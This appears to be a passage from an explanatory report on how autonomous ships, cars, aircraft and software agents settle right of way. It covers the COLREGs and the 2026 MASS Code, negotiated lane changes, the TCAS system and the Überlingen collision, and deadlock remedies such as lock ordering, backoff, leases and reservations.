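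A crew could gain priority by showing lights for a condition its vessel is not in, and other crews would find this hard to check from a distance. The rules explicitly prohibit some false signals. A vessel that is not fishing must not show fishing signals, and a sailing boat that is also using its engine must hoist a cone, point down, by day. But the ranking ignores how urgent a voyage is, so crews have no reason to exaggerate urgency as the delivery vans did in the earlier example.

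### Turns and whistles as signals

Rule 16 requires the give-way vessel to act early and substantially. Under Rule 8, any change of course or speed should be large enough for another vessel to notice readily, by eye or on radar, and the vessel should avoid a series of small changes. The maneuver therefore both prevents the collision and signals that the vessel is giving way.

If the container ship turns 5° to starboard 15 minutes before the predicted collision, it will pass 0.19 miles from the tanker, whose crew may not notice the turn. A 30° turn at the same point increases the distance to 1.1 miles and is much easier to see. If the container ship waits until 5 minutes before the collision, a 30° turn leaves 0.37 miles between them. These figures ignore the time a ship takes to turn, which makes a late turn even less effective. A large turn is also more credible than a statement of intent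 that the tanker's crew can't verify, because the ship has already begun the maneuver and the crew can confirm it by radar.

The tanker, as stand-on vessel, has duties under Rule 17 that change as the ships get closer:

1. At first it must keep its course and speed.
2. It may act as soon as it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not taking appropriate action.
3. It must act once the ships are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone.

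The U.S. Coast Guard (1973) explained that the 1972 revision would let the stand-on vessel act somewhat sooner than the previous rules did.

The passing distances show why the tanker should hold its course at first. The table assumes that any turn is 30° and happens 15 minutes before the vessels would collide.

| Tanker's action | Container ship holds course | Container ship turns to starboard |
|---|---|---|
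| Holds course | 0 miles | 1.1 miles |
| Turns to starboard | 1.1 miles | 2.1 miles |
| Turns to port | 1.1 miles | 0 miles |

If the stand-on tanker turns to port while the container ship gives way by turning to starboard, the two turns cancel out and the ships still collide. For this reason, under Rule 17, a power-driven stand-on vessel that acts in a crossing should avoid turning to port for a vessel on its port side. A port turn would work if the container ship did nothing, but a starboard turn works whether or not the container ship gives way.

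Vessels also use whistles to signal some of their intentions. Under Rule 34, a power-driven vessel in sight of another sounds one short blast when turning to starboard, two when turning to port, and three when running its engines astern. It does not wait for a reply. Five or more short blasts mean that the crew does not understand what the other vessel is doing or doubts that it is doing enough to avoid a collision. A vessel nearing a blind bend sounds one prolonged blast, and any approaching vessel within hearing around the bend answers, so the two can detect each other before they are in sight.

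On American inland waters, one short blast means "I intend to leave you on my port side," and the other vessel repeats the signal if it agrees. The international rules require such agreement only when one ship wants to overtake another in a narrow channel and the other must move to let it pass safely. A ship's software must therefore interpret the same blast differently when the ship enters a river from the sea.

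### Where the rules are hard to program

Rule 8 calls for action "in ample time" and with regard to "good seamanship". Under Rule 2, a crew that follows the other rules must still take any precautions required by ordinary seafaring practice or special circumstances. Officers can interpret this wording from experience, but programmers need numerical values to implement it. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) notes that terms such as "safe distance" have no standard quantitative definition. It describes one attempt to use fuzzy logic to turn distance, relative speed and maneuverability into graded advice such as "slightly adjust" or "strongly avoid".

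The COLREGs establish shared expectations about which ship should give way, but much weaker ones about when, so different makers may program their ships to act at different times. Suppose a container ship must give way to a tanker, and its software plans to turn 6 minutes before the predicted collision. The tanker's software, however, decides that the container ship is failing to give way if it has not turned by 8 minutes before. Each program might be defensible on its own, but together they would cause the tanker to maneuver unnecessarily just before the container ship turned.

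The same review cites a fault-tree analysis of 513 reported collisions, which found that violations of the COLREGs were the largest contributing factor. This supports using machines that follow the rules more consistently than people do, but it doesn't show that the rules are precise enough for different machines to follow them in the same way.

The rules for overtaking, meeting and crossing deal with ships in pairs, so a ship's duties can conflict when three or more vessels are involved. If the example also includes a ferry 4 miles west and 4 miles north of the container ship, heading east at 12 knots, all three ships will reach the same point in 20 minutes. The container ship must give way to the tanker but hold its course for the ferry. The tanker must hold its course for the container ship but turn to starboard for the ferry, which it is meeting head-on. Only the ferry has compatible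 duties, because it can turn to starboard both to give way to the container ship and to avoid the tanker.

The COLREGs do not rank these conflicting duties. Rule 2 permits ships to depart from the rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger, and under Rule 8 a turn should not create another close encounter. A careful officer might slow down before the conflict developed. Software can do the same, but its designers have to decide which duty takes priority, and that choice is not visible from other ships.

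**Restricted visibility.** In fog, Rule 19 removes the stand-on role for vessels not in sight of each other. A vessel that detects another by radar alone must take avoiding action if there is a risk of collision. As far as possible, it should not turn to port for a vessel ahead of its beam, unless it is overtaking that vessel. In the example, both ships would probably turn to starboard, and the tanker would have to act instead of initially holding its course.

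The change depends on whether the vessels are "in sight", which Rule 3 defines as one being visually observable from the other. This was clear enough for a human lookout, but a thermal camera might show a ship that no one could see by eye, and the definition does not settle whether that counts. If the tanker's software treats the ships as in sight and the container ship's does not, the two ships will apply different rules to the same encounter.

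Officers on two ships sometimes agree by VHF radio to pass each other in a way that the steering rules do not prescribe. The American inland version of Rule 14 allows this with the words "unless otherwise agreed", but the international version has no such exception. The inland Rule 34 also lets a radio agreement replace the whistle signals.

The officer of a northbound ship might propose by radio to pass an oncoming ship starboard to starboard, wrongly believe the proposal was accepted, and turn to port, toward the west. If the oncoming ship is autonomous, cannot interpret the call and follows Rule 14, it will turn to starboard, also toward the west. Even a real agreement can mislead the crew of a third vessel who did not hear it and expect both ships to turn to starboard.

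### Testing software against the rules

Engineers have tried several ways of building the COLREGs into navigation software. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) describes some systems that simulate candidate maneuvers and compare their hazards, and others that learn by trial and error with objectives based on the rules. The review lists interpreting the rules and turning them into algorithms as continuing challenges.

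To check compliance automatically, engineers need a rule that a computer can mark as kept or broken. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) writes the give-way duties in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen and when. In simplified form, its specification is

always (persistent encounter ⇒ maneuver within [tₚ, tₚ + tₘ] and no collision course within [tₙ, tₙ + 2tₘ]),

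where tₘ is the time allowed for the maneuver, and tₚ and tₙ mark the start of the two time windows. The vessel passes if it makes the right kind of turn in the first window and is clear of the collision course at some point in the second. The same form covers overtaking, head-on and crossing encounters.

This makes "early" testable, but only after the designer has chosen the time limits. It also covers only encounters between two power-driven vessels in which the autonomous one must give way. These three rules don't cover the harder judgment of when a stand-on vessel should stop trusting the other ship.

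*Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) reports a more recent test in which two vessels had to plan around each other. They met in ten head-on and ten crossing encounters, with no collisions or rule violations. The software updated its control decisions on both vessels 10 times a second, and one crossing was over within 15 seconds. In a head-on encounter, each vessel planned to make half of the avoiding maneuver and predicted that the other would make the other half. In a crossing, the give-way vessel planned to make most of the maneuver and predicted that the stand-on vessel would hold its course, while the stand-on vessel predicted that the give-way vessel would pass behind it.

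The vessels' predictions were compatible without negotiation, as right of way is meant to ensure. But both vessels ran the same planner, so each was predicting an agent that reasoned the same way. A human crew or another company's software might turn later or less sharply. Because neither vessel broke a rule, the 20 encounters did not test what the stand-on vessel would do if the other failed to give way.

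Twenty successes are also too few to show that the failure rate is low. If the encounters were independent and equally difficult, a system that failed in 14 percent of them would have about a 5 percent chance of passing all 20. Ships would need far more tests, including tests in fog, with several vessels at once, and with crews that ignore the rules.

### What the MASS Code keeps and adds

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, decided to keep the COLREGs for autonomous ships and regulate the technology around them. In May 2026, its Maritime Safety Committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (MASS Code). The voluntary code took effect on 1 July 2026 and covers ships that can operate to some degree without human interaction, including remotely controlled ships.

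The Code requires these ships to comply with the COLREGs and their navigation systems to have a means of doing so. An autonomous ship therefore gets no special place in the right-of-way ranking. If it meets a conventional ship on a crossing course, the same vessel gives way as if both were conventional.

Most of the additions concern how an owner shows that the ship is safe and how people stay in control of it. The owner must define the conditions in which the ship can operate, assess the risks, and plan a fallback state for when it can no longer stay within those conditions. The navigation system must continuously monitor the ship's surroundings and predict how they will change. Its override must be simple, independent of the system it overrides, and able to transfer control immediately. When crews hand over remote control, only one place may control the ship at a time.

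*IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary by the ship classification society DNV, states that the Code applies to individual autonomous functions even when a crew aboard handles the rest. Remote operations centers also need certificates. Each ship must have a human master, who may be ashore but must be able to intervene. According to Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026), the people responsible should also be able to understand the system's outputs and verify its decisions.

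Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees a contradiction in a draft of the code, which defines autonomous functions as working without human intervention but also requires human oversight and control. Friedman therefore questions whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice. One answer is that a person can supervise a function without taking part in each decision, but this works only if there is time to intervene. A master ashore might have time to review the container ship's 20-minute encounter with the tanker, but would have almost none during the 15-second crossing in the urban-waterways test.

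The Code does little to resolve the vague parts of the COLREGs. It calls for "timely" changes of course and speed, based on an assessment of the risk, but its navigation chapter sets no passing distance or deadline for giving way. It also does not explain what an autonomous ship should do when its duties to several vessels conflict.

The COLREGs also require a lookout by ear, and a ship in fog must generally slow down when it hears a fog signal ahead. Yet *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that most autonomous navigation systems cannot evaluate sound signals or VHF hails. The article, based on a February draft, noted that the Code set no specific standard for either ability, and the navigation chapter the IMO adopted sets none either. A ship can hardly comply with the COLREGs without some way of hearing, through microphones or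 a remote crew, but regulators have no common test for this ability.

The Code applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, as the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026) explains, and the IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller ones where practicable. It does not cover high-speed cargo craft or warships. Governments will collect evidence from its use during an "experience-building phase" before they make it compulsory. The IMO plans to work on the mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026).

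That schedule may slip. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations considered it unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group ran out of time to discuss a framework for the experience-building phase and postponed the discussion to the committee's December 2026 session.

### Whether autonomous ships need their own signal

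The IMO has not given autonomous ships their own light, shape or sound signal. The Code's navigation chapter prescribes none, and the committee's record of its May work on the Code contains no decision on one. The draft tasks for the December working group cover the experience-building phase and requests to other IMO bodies, with no separate item on signals.

An article in MarineLink argues that the simplest way to accommodate autonomous ships is to amend the COLREGs to add identifying lights, shapes and sound signals. It also quotes an earlier IMO review, which concluded that the COLREGs should keep as much of their current content as possible. In 2024, France and Spain proposed that IMO's code for autonomous ships explain how the steering and sailing rules apply when the operator is not on board, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 108th Session*. The committee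 passed the proposal to its working group, but the adopted navigation chapter contains no such explanation.

An identifying signal would be useful if autonomous ships react differently from crewed ones. An officer who knew that nobody aboard could answer a radio call would be less likely to rely on one. But if skippers learned that autonomous ships always gave way early, some might cut in front of them. The benefit depends on what other crews are required to do when they see the signal, so the COLREGs would have to specify that as well as the color of the light.

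Existing signals are a poor substitute for a dedicated one. An autonomous ship that showed the lights for a vessel "restricted in her ability to maneuver" would signal that fishing, sailing and ordinary power-driven vessels must keep out of its way, even if it could turn normally. Rule 20 permits extra lights that cannot be mistaken for the prescribed ones, but other crews would not know what they meant without a shared definition.

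The American inland rules are a closer model. They allow vessels doing public safety work, such as firefighting or search and rescue, to show alternating red and yellow flashing lights. The lights identify the vessel but give it no right of way, and its crew must follow the ordinary navigation rules.

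## Agreeing on a maneuver before making it

A driver who wants to change lanes must normally wait for a gap, because traffic in the other lane has right of way. In dense traffic the wait can be long. Agreement seeking lets a car ask a vehicle in that lane to make room. SAE International's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (J3186, 2023) defines messages and procedures for such requests. It leaves some decisions to the system's developers, including when to call off a maneuver. Researchers at Toyota and at Miguel Hernández University in Elche, Spain, have made these decisions for highway lane changes and simulated the results.

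### The handshake step by step

Suppose a car wants to move into the left lane, where a van is just behind it. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, in *Towards effective V2X maneuver coordinations*, set out the exchange as a series of states, each with its own message:

1. In the awareness state, both vehicles broadcast their planned trajectories at least once a second. The car finds that the van is blocking a lane change that would help it.
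2. The car starts the negotiation by sending a request every 100 milliseconds. The request identifies both vehicles and the maneuver, and says when the negotiation began and when the car expects to finish.
3. If the van accepts, it sends a response every 100 milliseconds. If it declines, it sends its ordinary plan within 100 milliseconds, and the car treats this as a refusal. The car gives up if it receives no acceptance within 1 second of starting.
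4. Once the car receives a response, it sends a confirmation every 100 milliseconds for the rest of the maneuver. When the first confirmation arrives, the van slows at 2 m/s² for one second and then holds its speed.
5. The car changes lanes when the gap is large enough, and both vehicles go back to broadcasting their plans. If the car is still in its old lane 3 seconds after its estimated finish, both abandon the maneuver.

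The estimated finish can be at most 5 seconds ahead, so the whole process takes no more than 8 seconds. The van opens about 7 m of extra space in 4 seconds by slowing. The researchers chose these time limits for their own version. They allowed one second for the negotiation so that it could still succeed if some messages were lost.

ETSI's 2024 study also allows a vehicle to offer help before anyone asks, make a counterproposal, or accept a request by changing the path prediction in its ordinary status messages. The study describes a message format from the German research project IMAGinE, in which each vehicle attaches a cost to its trajectories. The vehicle uses a positive cost on its current path to signal how much it needs cooperation, and a negative cost to signal how willing it is to help. Competing firms would have a reason to exaggerate their need, as the delivery vans did when they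 reported their own urgency.

### Why agreed maneuvers fail

The table shows how attempts ended in the first highway simulations of this handshake.

| Vehicles per km per lane | Succeeded | Other vehicle busy | Messages lost | Agreed but not carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62.3% | 9.2% | 0.05% | 28.4% |
| 15 | 54.8% | 8.3% | 0.06% | 36.8% |
| 20 | 43.1% | 14.1% | 0.08% | 42.7% |
| 25 | 27.0% | 24.9% | 0.08% | 48.0% |

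Fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts failed because of lost messages. Many more failed because the other vehicle was already coordinating a maneuver, although the table overstates this problem because a car could ask the same busy vehicle repeatedly, and each refusal counted as another failure.

Even after two vehicles agreed on a maneuver, it often failed. The success rate was 69 percent at the lowest traffic density and 36 percent at the highest. In most failures, traffic changed after the vehicles had agreed, and the car could not change lanes before the time limit.

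One vehicle can also act as if a coordination is still under way after the other has left it. If the car completes its lane change and returns to broadcasting plans once a second, the van keeps its reduced speed and turns down other requests until the next plan arrives. If the van instead misses every confirmation, it drops out at the 1-second limit, but the car keeps sending confirmations and waits for a gap that the van is not making.

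Molina-Masegosa and colleagues proposed several remedies, and the group has since built most of them into its simulations. The van now sends a status message every 100 milliseconds during the maneuver. Each vehicle treats any other kind of message from its partner as the end of the coordination. A vehicle that receives a coordination message must send its next message within 100 milliseconds. If that message arrives, the confusion lasts about a tenth of a second instead of up to a second.

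In their 2025 comparison of lane changes with and without shared plans, Molina-Masegosa and colleagues did not let a car start a coordination within 500 m of another coordination, to avoid requests to busy vehicles. As a result, almost no negotiations failed, but one lane change could block others over a long stretch of road.

A car changing lanes can also ask a different vehicle to make a gap. Neither ETSI nor SAE specifies how it should choose, and most researchers assume that it asks the vehicle immediately behind it in the target lane. In *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations*, the car considers up to four vehicles in that lane and picks the nearest one that could make a usable gap. It chose the first vehicle in 70 to 80 percent of coordinations and the second in nearly all the rest, because a gap made farther back rarely reaches the car within the 5 seconds it can predict. Considering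 the second vehicle as well as the first led to more attempts at coordination, with about the same success rate.

Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026) tested cancellation in *When Cooperation Should End*. The car cancels if it no longer has a reason to change lanes, for example because its own lane has sped up. It repeats the cancellation every 100 milliseconds until the van replies with an ordinary plan. On average, cancellation halved the time vehicles spent in coordinations that failed or were called off. At densities of 20 to 35 vehicles per kilometer per lane, the number of successful lane changes rose by 5 to 7 percent.

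However, vehicles also started 20 to 30 percent more coordinations at medium and high densities. Successes per attempt therefore fell by roughly 11 to 19 percent, and many of the extra attempts were also canceled. The van brakes only during the first second of the maneuver, so a later cancellation can't prevent the braking, though it lets the van speed up again sooner. The reason to change lanes can also disappear and return within seconds, so the car may cancel a maneuver that would have worked.

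### A track test and an unfinished standard

In *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios*, Leiva Ricart and Domingo Mateu (2026) demonstrated a negotiated lane change on a proving ground. Their prototype had a level 3 automated driving system, which drives under certain conditions but needs a person to take over on request. A neighboring vehicle announced a planned cut-in, the two exchanged messages to settle the timing and their trajectories, and the prototype slowed down to let the other vehicle in. The test shows that such a negotiation can run on a real automated driving system, but not how often it would succeed in dense traffic, where most of the simulated attempts failed.

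The demonstration used the Maneuver Coordination Message from ETSI TS 103 561, the planned European specification. Leiva Ricart and Domingo Mateu described work on it as ongoing, and *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* also described it as work in progress in June 2026. SAE International published the first edition of J3186 in March 2023.

J3186 covers only cooperation between vehicles, while ETSI's study also considers requests from roadside equipment and central control systems. A car using J3186 can request a piece of road as a box at a given position, a box defined by the vehicles around it, or a trajectory. ETSI's study considers only trajectories, but according to it, work on the specification would take the differences into account. A car equipped for only one format could not negotiate with a van equipped only for the other.

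### Why repetition is enough in practice

The car and the van can never both be certain that they have agreed, because any message might get lost. Computer scientists illustrate this with the two generals problem. Two generals will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. One general proposes a time but doesn't know whether the proposal arrived. The other sends an acknowledgment but doesn't know whether it arrived, so the first general must acknowledge the acknowledgment, and so on.

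No finite number of messages solves the problem. Suppose some exchange guarantees a joint attack, and take the shortest such exchange. The sender of the last message cannot know whether it arrived, so they must attack either way. The other general must then attack even if the message is lost, because otherwise the sender would attack alone. The last message is therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the exchange was the shortest. Only a plan that needs no messages, such as right of way, avoids the problem.

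Vehicles can instead accept a small risk of failure. If the car sends ten requests in a second and each has an independent 30 percent chance of being lost, the chance of losing all ten is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. But the response and the confirmation also have to get through. If each of the three steps takes at least a tenth of a second, the vehicles need three successful transmissions in ten tries, and about 0.16 percent of negotiations run out of time. The half-second limit in *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* allows only five tries, which raises that figure to about 16 percent at the same loss rate.

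Real losses often come in bursts. If a truck blocks the signal or the channel is congested for more than a second, none of the ten requests gets through, and sending them faster would not help. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues consider congestion a more likely cause of consecutive losses than a blocked signal, because vehicles that coordinate are usually close together. They recommend that congestion control make applications send messages less often, so that the radio doesn't have to drop messages in the middle of a negotiation.

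A failed agreement does little harm in a lane change. If only the van treats the lane change as agreed, it slows down unnecessarily. If only the car does, it waits for a gap that does not appear. In both cases, the car moves over only when it detects enough room, so safety does not depend on the last message arriving.

### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

Aircraft cannot stop and wait if a negotiation fails. Airliners therefore carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic control and tells pilots to climb or descend. Each aircraft's system selects a direction and signals to the other which direction to avoid, without asking for consent.

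About once a second, TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft. The delay in each reply gives the distance r, and the reply itself contains the altitude. If the distance is changing at rate ṙ, which is negative when the aircraft are getting closer, the time left is approximately

τ = −r / ṙ.

At the cruising altitudes of airliners, TCAS warns the crew of traffic when τ is about 48 seconds and gives instructions for avoiding it when τ is about 35 seconds. Two airliners approaching head-on at a combined 900 knots are still almost 9 nautical miles apart when their crews get these instructions.

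To choose between climbing and descending, TCAS predicts the vertical separation each would produce. It generally selects the direction that gives more separation, but favors one that does not cross the other aircraft's altitude. If it selects a climb, it sends the other aircraft a message not to pass above, and the other TCAS then selects a descent. The units repeat these messages every second while the threat lasts. Because the choice depends on altitude, the higher aircraft will often climb and the lower one descend even before a message arrives.

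If both units choose the same direction at the same time, the unit on the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. Each aircraft has a unique 24-bit address, so both units can determine which one must change without further negotiation.

The directions matter as much as the maneuvers. Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude receive their instructions 25 seconds before they would collide, and each crew takes 5 seconds to react and then climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute. The table leaves out the time the aircraft need to reach that rate.

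| | Second aircraft stays level | Second aircraft descends |
|---|---|---|
| First aircraft climbs | 500 feet apart | 1,000 feet apart |
| First aircraft descends | 500 feet apart | 0 feet apart |

Unlike TCAS, its successor ACAS X selects advice from a table calculated in advance. Its designers model how aircraft move and how pilots respond, including the uncertainty in both, and assign penalties to collisions and unnecessary alerts. A computer then calculates the best advice for each situation. The version for airliners keeps TCAS's coordination messages, so aircraft with the old and new systems can still choose opposite directions.

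Safety studies estimate that TCAS reduces the risk of a midair collision by a factor of 3 to 5. These estimates rely heavily on simulated encounters, because actual collisions are too rare to measure the effect directly. TCAS depends on accurate altitude reports from the other aircraft, and on both crews following its instructions.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people aboard, many of them schoolchildren. A DHL Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, and their routes crossed near Überlingen in southern Germany, where controllers in Zurich managed the airspace.

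One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had put the radar system's visual conflict warning and the main telephone line out of service. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to call but could not get through. The Zurich controller was also handling a delayed flight to another airport and noticed the conflict less than a minute before the collision.

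| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic. |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend 1,000 feet quickly. |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev. |
| 22 | TCAS tells the 757 to descend faster. |
| 13 | The 757's crew report by radio that they are descending on TCAS advice. |
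| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at about 34,900 feet. |

The 757's crew followed TCAS. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but another pilot replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew continued to descend. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The two TCAS units had coordinated correctly, and the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed the TCAS instructions. The controller's instruction could also have worked on its own. By the time of the collision the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet, so it would have passed well below the 757 if the 757 had stayed level. Together the instructions were dangerous because the controller's sent the Tupolev down and TCAS's sent the 757 down.

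The controller did not know this, because the TCAS advice did not appear on the radar screen and the controller missed the radio report from the 757's crew. In SAE's classification, the Tupolev's crew had received a command under prescriptive cooperation that contradicted a plan the two aircraft had already coordinated.

The international rules were unclear on whether the Tupolev's crew should follow TCAS or the controller. German investigators found the rules incomplete and partly contradictory, and a manual for the Tupolev described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. A crew could reasonably have concluded that the controller had priority, while the 757's crew relied on TCAS having priority.

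The same problem had appeared in an earlier near miss, on 31 January 2001. A Japanese controller meant to tell one Japan Airlines jet to descend but told another instead. TCAS told the second jet to climb, but its captain followed the controller and descended, while the first jet also descended, following TCAS. The two aircraft, with 677 people aboard, narrowly avoided each other, and the evasive maneuver injured 100 people.

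In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization explicitly required pilots to follow TCAS advice to climb or descend even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. TCAS is the better choice in the last seconds because it updates about once a second and has already coordinated with the other aircraft. A controller relies on slower radar updates and may not know what TCAS has advised.

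Crews may not always obey a priority rule, so engineers revised TCAS to better detect when one aircraft is moving against its advice. The newer version can then reverse its advice to the other aircraft. In a situation like Überlingen, it could instruct the 757 to climb once the Tupolev was clearly still descending.

Any standard that lets agents receive instructions from more than one source must rank those sources, and every maker must implement the same ranking. Suppose a van agrees to stop at a crossing so that a car can go first, and roadside equipment then signals the van to keep moving. If the van is programmed to follow the equipment and the car is programmed to rely on the agreement, both may enter the crossing.

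## Settling competing claims to the same resource

Priority to the right determines which of two vans goes first at a crossing, but it fails when four vans arrive at the same moment, one on each road. Each van has another on its right and must wait for it, so none of them moves even though all four follow the rule correctly.

### The dining philosophers

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra illustrated this problem with five philosophers at a round table. One fork lies between each pair of neighbors, and a philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. Suppose each follows the same program: pick up the left fork, wait until the right one is free, pick it up, eat, and put both down. If all five start together, each takes the left fork and then waits forever for the right one, because the neighbor holding it will not put it down before eating.

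In 1971, Edward Coffman and colleagues listed four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock:

1. Only one agent at a time can use a resource.
2. Agents keep what they hold while they wait for more.
3. Nobody can take a resource away from its holder.
4. The agents wait in a circle, each for something the next one holds.

Breaking any one of these conditions prevents deadlock, but it is not enough to tell the philosophers to give up and try again. If each puts the left fork down after a minute and picks it up again a minute later, all five will do so in step. Computer scientists call this livelock, where agents keep acting but make no progress.

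### Claiming in a fixed order

The oldest remedy is to number the forks from 1 to 5 and have each philosopher take the lower-numbered fork first. Four of them still begin with the fork on their left, but the one between forks 5 and 1 must begin with fork 1.

A circle of waiting philosophers is now impossible. Each philosopher in the circle would hold a fork and wait for a higher-numbered one, held by the next philosopher. If h₁, h₂, …, hₖ are the forks they hold, then

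h₁ < h₂ < … < hₖ < h₁,

which no set of numbers can satisfy.

The remedy needs no messages, but it can be slow. Suppose philosophers 1 to 4 each hold the fork with their own number, and philosopher 5 waits without a fork. Only philosopher 4 can eat, because only fork 5 is free. Philosopher 3 eats next, then 2, 1 and 5. The five meals take five turns, although a good schedule would need only three because two philosophers can eat at once. Agents must also know in advance which resources they will need. A program that holds file 7 and then discovers that it needs file 3 has to release file 7 and start again.

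Designers can rank the agents instead of the resources, as aircraft do when they break ties by address. At the four-van crossing, the van with the lowest serial number could go first. This is quick, but the same vans would lose every time. Ranking claims by age, and using serial numbers only to break exact ties, is fairer because a claim that keeps losing eventually becomes the oldest. But the vans then need synchronized clocks, and a van could gain priority by backdating its claim.

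### Waiting a random time

Early Ethernet networks connected many computers to one shared cable, and two messages sent at once garbled each other. The computers spaced out their retries using a method called binary exponential backoff. After its nth failed attempt in a row, a sender waited a random number of time slots between 0 and 2ⁿ − 1, then tried again.

Two senders pick the same slot with probability 1/2ⁿ. The chance that they are still tied after three retries is

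1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64,

or about 1.6 percent. After five retries it is 1 in 32,768. The range doubles because a sender doesn't know how many others are competing, and repeated failures suggest that there are many.

The average wait after the nth failure is (2ⁿ − 1)/2 slots, or 3.5 slots after the third. A slot lasted 51.2 microseconds on the original 10-megabit Ethernet standard, so people didn't notice the wait. Vans would need slots of perhaps a second, long enough for one van to start moving and the others to see it. A failed attempt must also be harmless. A computer can resend a garbled message, but vans can't retry after a crash, so they should apply the random delay to their announcements and move only after a claim goes unopposed.

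Backoff can also favor whoever won last. Suppose two senders tie, and the first wins the retry. It resets its failure count to zero, then ties with the second again over its next message. The winner now picks from 2 slots and the loser from 4, so the winner goes first with probability 5/8, the loser goes first with probability 1/8, and otherwise they tie again. If the winner wins again and the pattern repeats, the odds become 13 to 1 in its favor.

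Computers usually generate "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value, so two vans that run identical software and start from the same value will always draw the same delays. Each van's starting value should include something unique, such as its serial number.

### Locks that expire

A lock gives one agent exclusive use of a resource until the agent releases it. If the agent crashes first, any agent waiting for the resource will wait forever. Many systems therefore grant a lease, which is a lock that expires unless its holder renews it.

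Suppose an agent takes a 30-second lease on a file and renews it every 10 seconds. If it crashes, the others wait between 20 and 30 seconds. A shorter lease would reduce this wait, but a brief network fault could then cause a working agent to lose its lock.

An agent can also stall without crashing. It might take the lease, freeze for 40 seconds, and then write to the file without noticing that another agent now holds the lease. Checking whether the lease has expired before writing doesn't fully solve this, because the agent can freeze between the check and the write. A safer design numbers the leases in order. Once the file store has issued lease 8, it refuses any write that carries lease 7.

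When a lease expires, the resource becomes free, but agents still need a way to settle who gets it next. In the dining philosophers problem, if all five leases run out together, all five philosophers can take their left forks again, so leases still need a queue, a fixed order or a random delay. Leases that agents can't renew are also unfair to long tasks, because a job that takes 40 seconds never finishes under a 30-second limit.

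Leases suit files, including those that several coding agents edit, because a system can undo half-finished work. They suit roads less well, because a van that has broken down in a crossing still occupies it after its lease expires.

### Reservations from a central allocator

The philosophers could also hire a waiter who lets no more than four of them sit down at once. With four people and five forks, someone can always get a second fork. But everyone must obey the waiter, and if the waiter falls ill, nobody can eat.

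In 2004, Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin proposed a reservation system for road intersections. A computer called the intersection manager divides the intersection into a grid of small tiles. An approaching car sends its expected arrival time, speed, size and intended route. The manager simulates the car's path to find which tiles it would cover at each moment. If all of them are free at those times, the manager reserves them and sends a confirmation. Otherwise it rejects the request, and the car slows down and sends another. No car may enter without a reservation, so a lost message wastes a slot but doesn't cause a crash.

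Suppose a van travelling at 50 km/h is 50 m from an intersection tile that another van has reserved until 0.5 seconds after the first would arrive. The first van can avoid the conflict by slowing to an average of about 44 km/h. At a traffic light, it might have stopped for half a minute. In Dresner and Stone's simulations, the reservation system did two to three orders of magnitude better than traffic lights on their measure of delay. Every simulated car was automated and obeyed the intersection manager, so these figures describe an ideal case.

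The manager handled requests in the order they arrived. This sounds fair, but Michael Levin and colleagues showed in 2016 that such a system can cause longer delays than traffic lights. A few cars from a side street can repeatedly interrupt traffic on a main road, whereas a light would hold those cars and let them cross together. The manager could instead rank cars by urgency, but this would encourage exaggerated claims.

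Drone operators reserve airspace in a similar way before takeoff. A flight plan consists of blocks of airspace, each with a time window. Two plans conflict only if they overlap on the map, in altitude and in time. If one drone will survey a field at 60 to 90 m from 10:00 to 10:10, another can cross the same field at 80 to 110 m from 10:10, or at any time if it stays above 90 m.

Competing companies plan drone flights, and no one company has to approve every plan. Under a 2021 standard from ASTM International, they share an index that records which plans might overlap. Each plan has a version code that changes whenever the plan does. To register a new flight, a company must submit the current codes of all nearby plans, which proves that it has looked at them. If a rival has filed a nearby plan in the meantime, the codes no longer match, so the index rejects the request and the company checks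 again. Two companies therefore can't both claim the same block of airspace without knowing about each other.

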